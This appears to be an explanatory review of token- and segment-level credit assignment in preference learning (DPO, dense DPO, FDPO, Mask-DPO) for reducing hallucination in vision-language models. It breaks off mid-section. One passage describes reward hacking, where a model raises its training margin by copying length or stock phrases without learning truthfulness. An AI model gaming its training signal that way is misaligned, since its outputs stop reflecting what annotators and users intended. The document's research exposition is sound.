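# Segment-level and token-level credit assignment in preference learning to reduce hallucination

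## Preference learning, hallucination and the problem of one verdict per answer

In language model training, credit assignment means deciding how much each part of an answer counts in the training signal. The problem is most acute in preference learning, where a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). Each mark applies to the whole answer, so although a sixty-word rejected answer may go wrong in only three words, the mark doesn't identify which three. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to direct the signal to the faulty part of the answer. Some target single tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time. Others target segments, which are runs of consecutive tokens ranging from a phrase to a sentence.

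Most of this work concerns hallucination in vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. A hallucination is content in an answer that is unsupported by the image or, in a text-only task, by the facts.

### Vision-language models and their mistakes

*Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Lan and colleagues, 2026) divides a vision-language model into three modules. The perceptual module, usually a Vision Transformer, cuts the image into patches, adds each patch's position, and turns the result into vectors. The cross-modal module maps those vectors into the space the language model uses to represent text; some designs do this with little more than a projection matrix. The response module is an ordinary language model, such as Vicuna or LLaMA, that writes the answer token by token. Each token depends on the mapped image, the user's question and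 every token already written, so a false word becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer.

Errors can arise in each module. Guo and colleagues list a poor match between visual and textual representations, errors in the training text that the model reproduces, and the language model's stored knowledge, which may be wrong or may conflict with the picture. Random sampling of tokens also contributes. Earlier models were also influenced by learned language patterns. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) describe a captioning system that reported "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. A model that predicted objects from the image alone proposed a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while a model that predicted the last word from the preceding text alone ranked "fork" first. Across the systems they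 compared, those that hallucinated more tended to make the mistakes that a text-only model would make.

Vision-language models make errors about more than objects. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators correct the false segments in answers to about 1,400 prompts, and the corrections give a rough breakdown of one model's errors, those of Muffin. Objects accounted for 41.2% (a chair in a room without chairs), positions for 20.3% (a cup described as left of the plate when it is on the right), numbers for 16.5%, attributes such as colour for 10.0%, actions for 5.3% and everything else for 6.8%. The annotated answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, so the typical answer was a mostly accurate description with two or three errors.

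Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, found the same pattern when they asked nine models to describe images. On average, 4.6% of the objects GPT-4V named were not in the picture, yet 30.7% of its descriptions contained at least one such object. For LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many later studies train further, the figures were 7.8% and 36.4%. These levels are for 2023 models, but the gap between the two rates arises because an answer that makes many statements has many chances to include a false one. In the four models examined for position, hallucinated objects clustered in the middle and later parts of the answer. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that errors build on earlier errors. They also cut answers off at different lengths and found that longer answers covered a larger share of the real objects but were more likely to contain a hallucination. A model can therefore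 lower its hallucination rate by saying less, but users rarely want that.

### Direct preference optimization as a sum over tokens

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older way to train on preference pairs, first fits a separate reward model to the human judgements and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train without the separate reward model. Almost every credit-assignment method discussed below modifies that paper's loss or the pairs that go into it.

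Let $x$ be the prompt (with its image, if there is one), $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Suppose each answer has some reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring $y_w$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. The aim is a language model that earns a high reward without moving far from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a copy of the model as it stood before preference training. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. For any given reward, the best such model has a closed form:

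$$Z(x)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)=e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Both answers share the prompt, so it drops out of the difference between their rewards. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), averaged over all pairs, with $\pi_\theta$ as the model in training:

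$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big),\qquad \rho(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ is the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. It is positive when training has made the answer more likely and negative when training has made it less likely. Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The push has a single size for each pair, which depends on how badly the current log-ratios order the two answers.

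A language model computes the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, and the log of a product is a sum. Write $\ell_t$ for the log-ratio of the token $y_t$ given everything before it:

$$\ell_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\Big(\sum_{t}\ell^{\,w}_t-\sum_{t}\ell^{\,l}_t\Big)\right)$$

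Every token has a weight of one in its sum, whether it is the false number in the sentence or the word "the". A token weight multiplies $\ell_t$ so that some tokens can count more than others.

### Can DPO find the guilty token by itself?

The derivation above treats the whole answer as one action with one reward. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) reworks it for a model that writes one token at a time. It treats writing as a Markov decision process, the usual reinforcement learning framework for a series of choices. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Appending that token gives the next state. Any step may have a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same process for vision-language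 models, with the image added to the state.

Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward still to come from state $s$ if the best possible model writes the rest, less the price of departing from the reference model. Then the log-ratio of that best model satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

The right-hand side is the token's immediate reward plus the change it makes to the value $V^*$ of the answer so far. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the advantage of an action. A token that turns a still-correct description into a false one has a negative advantage, even if the penalty only arrives at the end. When the advantages are summed over an answer, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the starting state. Both answers start from the same prompt, so the starting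 value cancels when they are compared, and the result is the DPO loss again.

It follows that DPO's log-ratios can represent any token-level reward that fits the preference model, up to changes that alter neither the preferences nor the best policy (their Theorem 1). On this reading, DPO has always been able to treat tokens differently.

A model that can represent the right token rewards will not necessarily learn them. A single preference pair constrains only the difference between two sums of token rewards, and infinitely many ways of assigning credit to the tokens give the same difference. Rafailov and colleagues point out in *From r to Q* that how close the learned advantages come to the true ones depends on the training data. They demonstrate that the approach can work using Pythia 2.8B, a small text-only model, which they trained with ordinary DPO on human preferences between summaries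 of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, raising the salary from 38k to 250k and changing an entry-level position to a management one. In the trained model's log-ratios, the tokens of both errors stood out, while the remaining tokens kept about the same values. This is encouraging, but they present it as a qualitative result with a handful of further examples and call for larger studies. A reader can also spot these errors by comparing two texts, whereas spotting an error about an image requires comparing the text with the image.

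### Two dogs and a cat

An example with one preference pair illustrates the effect of the sum. The image is a photograph of two dogs and a cat on a grey sofa. The chosen answer is "On the sofa sit two dogs and a cat", and the rejected answer is "On the sofa sit three dogs and a cat". Each word counts as one token, and the log-ratios below are invented values for a model after some training.

| Word | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
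|---|---|---|---|
| On | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| the | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| sofa | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
| sit | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| two / three | +0.60 | −0.70 | +1.30 |
| dogs | +0.15 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| and | +0.05 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| a | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| cat | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| Sum | +1.10 | −0.30 | +1.40 |

With $\beta=0.5$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5\times1.40)=-\log 0.668\approx0.403$. Before training, the model and its reference copy are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and the loss is $\log 2\approx0.693$.

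The first four words cancel exactly, whatever their probabilities. "Sofa", for example, follows the same image, prompt and two words in both answers, so the model gives it the same probability in both. One copy enters the loss with a plus sign and the other with a minus. The two updates to the model's parameters also cancel, so these words receive no training signal from the pair.

The terms after the number cancel only partially, because the same words follow different contexts. The model may give "dogs" a slightly different probability after "sit two" than after "sit three". These differences are usually small, and here they add up to 0.10 of the total margin of 1.40. The number supplies the other 1.30. Plain DPO therefore puts about 93% of the margin on the one wrong word without using token weights, because the two answers differ only in that word.

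The rejected answer could instead be one written by somebody else, such as "Three dogs sit beside a cat on a grey sofa." Its first word differs from "On", so no later token has the same full context in both answers, and nothing cancels exactly. Even "dogs", "cat" and "sofa", which occur in both, follow different words. If the log-ratios are −0.10 for "Three", −0.05 for "sit", −0.05 for "beside", −0.10 for "grey" and zero for the rest, they sum to −0.30, so the margin over the chosen answer is again 1.40 and the loss is again 0.403. But "Three" now contributes only 0.10 of that margin, while "On the sofa sit", which cancelled in the edited pair, contributes 0.20. The model has therefore learned very little about the number of dogs, although the loss is the same as before.

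The next training step doesn't separate correct tokens from incorrect ones either. In DPO's gradient, each token in the rejected answer has the same coefficient, here $0.5\times\sigma(-0.70)\approx0.166$, and each token in the chosen answer has that coefficient with the opposite sign. The step therefore pushes down "Grey", which is true of the sofa, with the same coefficient as "Three".

### The two halves of the credit assignment problem

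Part of the problem is that training penalises the true words in a rejected answer along with the false ones. Zhang and colleagues point this out in vision-language models, where a rejected description may contain details the model read correctly from the image. Penalising those details could weaken abilities the model already has. With only two or three false segments in an answer of about sixty words, most of the penalised words may well be true.

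The other half of the problem lies in the chosen answer. An answer can win a comparison because it contains one error and its rival contains three, and training then reinforces the winner's error as much as its true statements. If the chosen answer were "On the sofa sit two dogs and a cat, next to a red lamp", and the room had no lamp, each such pair would make the model slightly more likely to invent lamps. Training can also reinforce irrelevant features. When the chosen answers in a dataset happen to be longer or to favour certain phrases, the model can raise its margin by copying the length or the phrases. Yu and colleagues warn that such misplaced credit leads to reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the training signal without acquiring the behaviour the annotators wanted.

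"Reward" and "penalty" here describe only the direction of the push, so a rewarded answer can still end up less likely than it was. DPO constrains the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, and both can fall while the difference grows. Averaged over answers sampled from the reference model, the log-ratio is at most zero, and it falls as soon as the trained model departs from the reference. Many practitioners first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) shows that in this case the chosen answers should on average become less likely during DPO. The lost probability goes to answers that appear in no pair and that nobody has checked against the image.

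Plain DPO can partly make up for having only one verdict per answer by averaging over many pairs. Over thousands of comparisons, "cat" and "grey" will appear about equally often in chosen and rejected answers, so the pushes on them should roughly cancel, while false statements will appear more often in rejected answers. This is presumably how the model in the Reddit demonstration learned to single out a wrong salary from verdicts on whole summaries. But averaging requires data, and hallucination may be a hard case for it. "Three" is false of this photograph and true of many others, so the model has to learn when the picture supports the word, which is a much finer pattern to recover from verdicts on sixty words at a time. Features that correlate with the verdict for the wrong reasons, such as length, do not average out however large the dataset grows.

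The sofa pair suggests two remedies. One is to build pairs in which the two answers differ only where the truth differs, so that the text they share largely cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. The other is to keep the pairs unchanged and weight the tokens unequally, which requires some source of information about which tokens should get more weight. Researchers disagree about which source to use. Candidates include people who mark the false words, automatic checkers, measures of how far a token depends on the image, and measures of what the model has missed in the image. The remedies can also overlap, since the corrected word in an edited pair already supplies nearly all of the margin before it gets any extra weight.

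### How researchers measure hallucination

The studies compare their methods on a small set of tests. Several of these rest on CHAIR, a pair of scores that Rohrbach and colleagues introduced for image captions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Lower scores are better for both. The original version recognises the 80 object types labelled in the COCO image collection and matches synonyms to them, so "player" counts as "person". CHAIR checks only objects, so "On the sofa sit three dogs and a cat" gets a perfect score of zero because the photograph does contain dogs and a cat. Apart from how reliable these tests are, their definitions determine which errors they can detect.

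Object HalBench applies the CHAIR idea to long descriptions. The version by Yu and colleagues uses 300 COCO images and eight wordings of a request for a detailed description. It reports two rates. The response-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated object, among answers that mention any COCO object. The mention-level rate is the share of all object mentions that are false.

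MMHal-Bench, from *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), has 96 images, each with its own question, and covers 12 broad object categories. GPT-4 scores each answer by comparing it with a human-written answer and a list of objects in the image.

In the first part of AMBER, a model describes 1,004 images. Wang and colleagues score the descriptions on four metrics: CHAIR, Cover (the share of the objects in the image that the answer mentions), Hal (the share of answers with any hallucinated object) and Cog (how often the answer names absent objects that annotators had listed as likely to be hallucinated for that image). In the second part, the model answers 14,216 yes/no questions about whether an object is present, what its attributes are and whether two objects touch. For these, they report accuracy and F1, which combines precision and recall.

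*HallusionBench* (2023) tests whether models misread an image and whether they rely on stored knowledge that contradicts the image. It has 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 346 figures, including charts, maps and well-known optical illusions. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes how some images appear in both original and edited forms, so that a model answering from memory contradicts the edited version.

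Yu and colleagues assembled MHumanEval from 146 items, 50 from Object HalBench and 96 from MMHal-Bench. Human annotators mark every hallucinated segment and its type (object, position, number or other). The score is the share of answers that contain any hallucination, so a single invented detail, such as a third dog on the sofa, is enough for an answer to count.

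## Letting people correct the false segments

A person who can see the image can identify the false words in an answer. For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues had annotators also replace those words with true ones, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. The original becomes the rejected answer and the edited version becomes the chosen one. Like the edited pair about the sofa, the two answers share most of their text, so comparing them shows which tokens the annotator changed. RLHF-V also gives those tokens extra weight during training, so it uses both of the remedies described above.

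### What a correction removes from the comparison

The usual alternative is to have annotators rank two answers. Suppose one answer counts the dogs correctly but invents a lamp, while the other miscounts the dogs and gets the rest of the room right. Annotators could reasonably disagree about which is better. Even if they agreed, the ranking wouldn't supply the correct description. If both answers misread a clock, for example, ranking them won't teach the model the right time.

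Yu and colleagues split the difference $Y$ between a chosen and a rejected answer into three parts:

$$Y=Y_p+Y_s+Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the behaviour that people prefer, such as being truthful. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, meaning features that happen to accompany the chosen answers but don't affect the judgement, such as frequent use of certain words. $Y_n$ is linguistic noise, the many ways of expressing the same meaning. The equation is a way of sorting differences, and nobody calculates its terms. A model that learns $Y_s$ learns the wrong behaviour. $Y_n$ doesn't push the model in any particular direction, but it hides the useful signal, so training needs more pairs.

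The two sofa answers, "On the sofa sit two dogs and a cat" and "Three dogs sit beside a cat on a grey sofa", differ in the number of dogs, which matters, and in word order, which doesn't. If chosen answers throughout the dataset tended to begin with a location, the model could also learn to begin that way. An annotator who only changes "three" to "two" creates a pair that differs only in the number. The strongest argument for correction is that the annotator does much of the credit assignment while editing, before anyone chooses a loss function.

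The argument is weaker for length. An annotator can fix a wrong number by changing one word, but would naturally fix an invented lamp by deleting it. Objects were the most common type of error in the RLHF-V data. If annotators deleted many of these wrong objects, the chosen answers would tend to be shorter, and the model could increase its margin by producing shorter answers. Accurate corrections would then have introduced a shallow bias in $Y_s$.

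The annotators corrected answers by Muffin, a model built on the 13-billion-parameter language model Vicuna. The prompts came from an existing instruction dataset and from GPT-4, which wrote requests for image descriptions. Yu and colleagues then trained the same model, so the corrections address mistakes that it tends to make.

A side experiment shows the risk of learning from a more capable model's answers instead. They fine-tuned their model on 1,200 long image descriptions by GPT-4V. It then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its MHumanEval answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. They attribute this to the model learning to give more detail than its vision could support. Corrected answers avoid this because they keep roughly the level of detail the model already had. However, the experiment used ordinary fine-tuning without rejected answers, so it doesn't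 directly compare two kinds of preference data.

### Giving the corrected words more weight

RLHF-V's training method is called dense direct preference optimization, or dense DPO. Let $y_u$ be the tokens of an answer that the annotator left unchanged and $y_c$ the tokens in corrected segments. In the rejected answer, $y_c$ contains the false words; in the chosen answer, it contains their replacements. Dense DPO replaces the log-probability of the answer with a weighted average:

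$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\right]$$

$$N=|y_u|+\gamma\,|y_c|$$

The rest of the DPO loss stays the same. The token weight $\gamma$ is greater than one, and Yu and colleagues set it to 5. The normaliser $N$ is the sum of all the weights in the answer. They added it to prevent longer answers from getting higher scores.

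If a rejected answer has 60 tokens and 6 of them are in corrected segments, equal weights make those 6 tokens account for 10% of the answer's score. With $\gamma=5$, the normaliser is $54+5\times6=84$, and the corrected tokens account for $30/84$, or about 36%. The other 54 tokens still account for 64%.

The increase from 10% to 36% applies to the score of one answer. The effect on the comparison between the two answers can be much smaller, because the text they share already cancels. In the edited sofa pair from the previous section, the number contributed 1.30 of a total margin of 1.40, or 93%, before weighting. Each sentence has nine words, one of them corrected, so $N$ is 13 for both. The weighted difference is $(5\times1.30+0.10)/13\approx0.51$, and the number's share rises only to 98%.

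Normalising can also undo some of the cancellation. The first four words of the sofa sentences still cancel exactly because both answers have the same $N$. Suppose instead that the six corrected tokens in the longer example were "next to a large red lamp" and that the annotator deleted them. The chosen answer then has 54 tokens, all unchanged, so its $N$ is 54, while the rejected answer's is 84. A word before the deletion has the same log-ratio $\ell$ in both answers, but its contribution to the comparison is now

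$$\frac{\ell}{54}-\frac{\ell}{84}\approx0.0066\,\ell.$$

In plain DPO, the words before the deletion would contribute nothing. Here each has a small leftover weight, one-ninth of the $5/84\approx0.0595$ given to each token of the invented lamp. But 27 such words together have as much weight as three lamp tokens, or half the weight of the whole false phrase.

In this case, the leftover signal pushes up the probability of the shared opening, which does little harm if the opening is true. When a correction makes the answer longer, training instead pushes that probability down slightly, even if the opening is true. Dense DPO therefore brings back a little of the misplaced credit that editing had removed, and the amount depends on how much each correction changes the answer's length.

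### How much the corrections improved Muffin

The complete RLHF-V recipe reduced the share of answers with a hallucinated object on Object HalBench from 50.5% for Muffin to 12.2%, and the share of object mentions that were false from 24.5% to 7.5%. On MHumanEval, where people check for every type of error, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. The 34.8% reduction in Yu and colleagues' abstract is the relative fall in object errors on MHumanEval. The relative fall across all error types is about 26%.

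Two other steps in the recipe don't involve the corrections. The first is fine-tuning Muffin on VQAv2, a large dataset of short questions about images with answers written by people. The second is leaving out random cropping, a common way to vary training images, because cropping can remove an object mentioned in the image's text, which teaches the model to describe things it can't see. The table shows the percentage of MHumanEval answers with each type of hallucination.

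| Training | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| VQAv2 step without the corrections | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| Full RLHF-V | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |
| RLHF-V with cropping kept | 18.5 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 59.6 |

Half of the overall improvement came with the VQAv2 step, which reduced the rate by 9.6 percentage points before the model had seen any corrections. Adding the corrections reduced it by another 9.6 points. (Training on the same corrected pairs with plain DPO gave 57.5%, so most of this second reduction doesn't depend on $\gamma$.)

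The two steps helped with different errors. Training on VQAv2 brought most of the improvement in numbers, but error rates for objects and positions rose slightly and improved only after training on the corrections. This breakdown supports the argument for human correction better than the overall figure does, because describing where things are in a scene is a different skill from answering a short question about it.

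Keeping cropping raised the overall rate from 55.5% to 59.6%, mainly through errors about positions and types outside the three columns. The object rate was lower with cropping, at 18.5%. The results for individual error types are rough because MHumanEval has only 146 items. A difference of 4.1 points is six answers, and each of the 9.6-point reductions is fourteen.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether their model, RLHF-V, names objects because they are typical of a scene. They took the ten most frequent objects in living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets, and compared how often models hallucinated them in those scenes with how often they did so across all images. On average, the hallucination rate was higher in the typical scenes by 1.7 points for RLHF-V, 5.0 points for GPT-4V and 9.2 points for LLaVA-1.5. They conclude that corrections teach the model how far it can reasonably generalise.

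The result is less clear in relative terms. In street scenes, RLHF-V's rate doubled from 2.3% to 4.6%, while LLaVA-1.5's rose by about a third, from 20.6% to 28.0%. A model that rarely hallucinates these objects tends to show a smaller increase in percentage points. Muffin is also missing from the comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the difference the corrections caused.

The answers remained useful by most of the paper's measures, though they seem to have become less detailed. On LLaVA Bench, where GPT-4 scores open-ended answers, the model's score rose from 89.3 to 93.1 for conversation but fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning. RLHF-V also matched GPT-4V on Object HalBench, with hallucinated objects in 12.2% of its answers, compared with 13.6% of GPT-4V's. But GPT-4V named 2.1 times as many objects per answer, which gave it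 more chances to make a mistake.

### Corrections compared with rankings

To compare corrections with rankings, Yu and colleagues trained Muffin on 2,200 human comparisons about hallucination from the LLaVA-RLHF project in place of their own data. Muffin's hallucination rate fell faster with the corrections, and 200 of them brought it to about the same level as all 2,200 comparisons. The rate kept falling as they added more corrections.

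According to *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, crowdworkers ranking answers for LLaVA-RLHF had to choose the more honest one, even if both contained hallucinations and one just had fewer. They considered helpfulness only when neither answer had a hallucination. These instructions make the credit problem easy to see, because an answer with several false statements can still become the chosen one.

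The rankings were cheap, however. LLaVA-RLHF paid $3,000 for 10,000 of them, or 30 cents each. At that price, 2,200 rankings cost $660, so 200 corrections would be the better buy if each cost less than $3.30, eleven times the price of a ranking. Yu and colleagues don't report what their corrections cost, so it is unclear whether they were that cheap. Finding and rewriting two or three errors in a sixty-word description surely takes longer than picking the better of two answers, but it may not take eleven times as long.

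The comparison also changed more than the form of the feedback. The answers people corrected were Muffin's own, while the ranked answers came from a fine-tuned version of LLaVA, so only the corrections trained Muffin on its own mistakes. The prompts also differed, and the ranked pairs had no corrected segments for $\gamma$ to emphasise. Each of these differences may have contributed to the advantage of 200 corrections over 2,200 rankings.

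Another RLHF-V experiment suggests that it matters which model wrote the corrected answers. When Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA on corrections of Muffin's answers, LLaVA's hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms, and its number of hallucinations fell by 13.8%. Adding the corrections to Muffin's training after the VQAv2 step reduced its rate by about 15%. The two models differ in other ways, but some of the benefit probably comes from fixing mistakes that the trained model would make.

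An independent comparison removes this advantage. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, trained LLaVA 1.6-7B with plain DPO on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs from each of several public datasets. They used a later release of the RLHF-V data, which has 5,700 pairs and includes answers from models other than Muffin. Their ranked pairs came from VLFeedback, in which GPT-4V graded answers from twelve models.

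They measured hallucination with MMHALBench-V, their version of MMHal-Bench in which the judge receives the image as well as the text. The original judge receives only text and sometimes marks a true detail as false because it is missing from the reference answer. The table also includes POPE, a set of questions about whether objects are present, and LLaVA-Bench, which covers general helpfulness. Object recall is the percentage of labelled objects that the model mentions when asked for a full description. Higher is better in every column.

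| Training data | MMHALBench-V | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 86.40 | 80.85 | 68.13 |
| GPT-4V rankings | 3.00 | 86.31 | 83.10 | 68.03 |
| Human corrections | 3.35 | 84.39 | 72.09 | 64.68 |

On MMHALBench-V, the human corrections improved the model more than twice as much as the rankings did, even without dense DPO or the benefit of correcting the model's own answers, which is good evidence that the correction pairs themselves help. But the model's LLaVA-Bench score fell almost nine points below its level before training, and the model mentioned fewer of the objects in the image. The rankings improved the LLaVA-Bench score and had almost no effect on object recall.

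We would expect this pattern if the corrections also taught the model to say less, and Amirloo and colleagues included object recall to detect that. The model could have learned to say less from deletions in the corrected data, or from the original answers, which may have been shorter than LLaVA 1.6's. The chosen answers in VLFeedback have the advantage of being the best of several from a group that includes strong models. Corrections make an existing answer more accurate but not more detailed, so a model that already writes good descriptions may learn little from them beyond accuracy.

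### Marking errors without correcting them

Annotators can save time by marking the false words without writing replacements. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, took this approach a few months before RLHF-V. For their dataset, M-HalDetect, the vision-language model InstructBLIP generated four descriptions of each of 4,000 COCO images. Ten annotators divided the 16,000 descriptions into segments and labelled each segment "accurate", "inaccurate", "analysis" or "unsure". The "analysis" label covers subjective remarks, such as a comment on the "vibrancy of urban life".

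They trained InstructBLIP on these labels with fine-grained direct preference optimization (FDPO), which doesn't need pairs. For each segment, let $r$ be the log-ratio of the whole segment, given the image, the prompt and all the preceding text. The loss for a segment is

$$\mathcal{L}=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(\beta r)&\text{if the segment is accurate}\\-\log\sigma(-\beta r)&\text{if the segment is inaccurate.}\end{cases}$$

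Training raises the probability of accurate segments and lowers that of inaccurate ones. This assigns credit directly, because a true statement gets a positive signal even when it is next to a false one. In the best version, analysis segments don't contribute to the loss.

FDPO trains on single segments, so it has no second answer to cancel the unknown term $Z(x)$, and its loss leaves the term out. The loss looks like DPO's, but the derivation from human comparisons no longer applies. Without a second answer, shared text doesn't cancel either, and the labels have to determine whether training makes each segment more or less likely.

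Yu and colleagues criticise FDPO because its labels don't show what the model should have written in place of a false segment. Suppose that after "On the sofa sit", a model gives "three" a probability of 50%, "two" 20%, "four" 20% and all other words 10%. If training lowers the probability of "three" to 20% and leaves the other words in the same proportions, "two" and "four" each rise to 32%. The model is still as likely to produce "four" as "two", the right number. Training on a correction from "three" to "two" would directly raise the probability of "two".

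Labels can sometimes provide the right answer indirectly. M-HalDetect has four descriptions of every image, and if another one correctly says "two dogs", its label will reinforce that wording. But this only works when the model gets the fact right in at least one description, so it helps least with mistakes the model makes every time.

The results show that marking errors is still useful. Gunjal and colleagues had people check descriptions of 50 new images and calculated the percentage of accurate words, leaving out passages of analysis. FDPO raised it from 71% to 83%, cutting the share of inaccurate words by 41%. They also used the labels to train a reward model that scores finished descriptions. Using it to choose the best of 64 descriptions from the original InstructBLIP gave 87%, but this requires generating 64 descriptions for every one the user sees.

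FDPO did much worse when training treated analysis as an error. When InstructBLIP always chose its most likely next token, accuracy was 70%, slightly below the untrained model. With random sampling, it was 58%, compared with 75% when training ignored analysis. The researchers suspect this happened because InstructBLIP often ends its descriptions with a general remark. Lowering the probability of that remark may have made the model keep writing after it had run out of true things to mention. This problem would be less likely with corrected pairs, because an unchanged closing remark would appear in both answers and its effect would mostly cancel.

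Gunjal and colleagues noticed that even in the successful version, the descriptions had become slightly more generic and perhaps less precise. Their results can't show whether labels or corrections work better, because they trained a different model from RLHF-V's and counted false words, whereas MHumanEval counts answers with at least one hallucination. A fair test would have annotators both mark and correct the same answers, then train the same model on each kind of feedback.

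### The objections of cost and a fixed weight

In *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) later argued that human correction relies on resource-intensive annotation and doesn't scale. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) also cite the expense of labelling by human experts or proprietary models.

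Yu and colleagues argue that correction needs little data. They used about 1,400 prompts, and training took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs. They also propose collecting feedback from vision-language models once those models are reliable enough. Later methods build preference pairs without human annotators. One is SENTINEL, a sentence-level method that Guo and colleagues describe in their survey.

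Other groups can also reuse the corrections, which spreads the cost. Gu and colleagues themselves trained on 5,000 RLHF-V pairs. They ignored the segment annotations, but the chosen answers were still corrections written by people. However, the corrections address the mistakes of the models that wrote the original answers, and the small improvement in LLaVA suggests that they are less useful for other models. A team that wants corrections of its own model's mistakes has to pay annotators again whenever those mistakes change.

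The other objection is that $\gamma$ gives every corrected segment the same weight per token. Gu and colleagues argue that the weight should depend on how closely the words relate to the image. In "next to a large red lamp", the words "to" and "a" get the same weight of 5 as "lamp", although they describe almost nothing in the image. Xiao and colleagues want the weight to reflect the severity of the error, so that training deals with the most serious hallucinations first. For example, getting a sofa's shade of grey wrong matters less than inventing a pedestrian in a description for a self-driving car.

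A fixed weight per token also makes longer errors count for more. The lamp phrase has six tokens and a total weight of 30, while "three" has a weight of 5, even though each is one mistake. Position errors may span a whole phrase, while number errors often involve a single word, so the method could emphasise position errors over number errors for no good reason.

Yu and colleagues argue only that corrected segments should count more than unchanged ones, because they reveal more about the annotator's judgement. This is a reason to set $\gamma$ above one, but not to give every error the same weight. Equal weights might be defensible because the annotator has already made the most important distinction by deciding what to change, and a more elaborate weighting could introduce new mistakes. Their experiments don't test this, since they report results for $\gamma=5$ and plain DPO but no other value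 or weighting rule.

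## Letting automatic checkers label sentences and tokens

An automatic checker is a model that reads an answer and labels the false parts. It costs much less than an annotator, and it can label new answers whenever the model in training changes. Its labels can be used to give some words more weight, as RLHF-V does with human corrections, or to select which text enters the training loss at all. With this selection, training never reinforces a false sentence or penalises a true one, whichever answer it appears in.

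### Training on selected sentences

*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to text-only models. (Gu, Wang and colleagues, who proposed Token Preference Optimization, are a different group.) It uses a checker, ANAH-v2, that goes through an answer sentence by sentence. ANAH-v2 checks whether each sentence states any facts, extracts the relevant information from a reference document and compares the sentence with it. Sentences labelled "no facts" or "no hallucination" count as true, and those labelled "contradictory" or "unverifiable" count as false.

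The model in training, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, writes 32 answers to each question. An answer's score is the share of its sentences that count as true. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected one. Let $\ell(s)$ be the log-ratio of a whole sentence $s$, given the question and everything written before it. The Mask-DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\Big[\sum_{\substack{s\in y_w\\ s\text{ true}}}\ell(s)-\sum_{\substack{s\in y_l\\ s\text{ false}}}\ell(s)\Big]\right)$$

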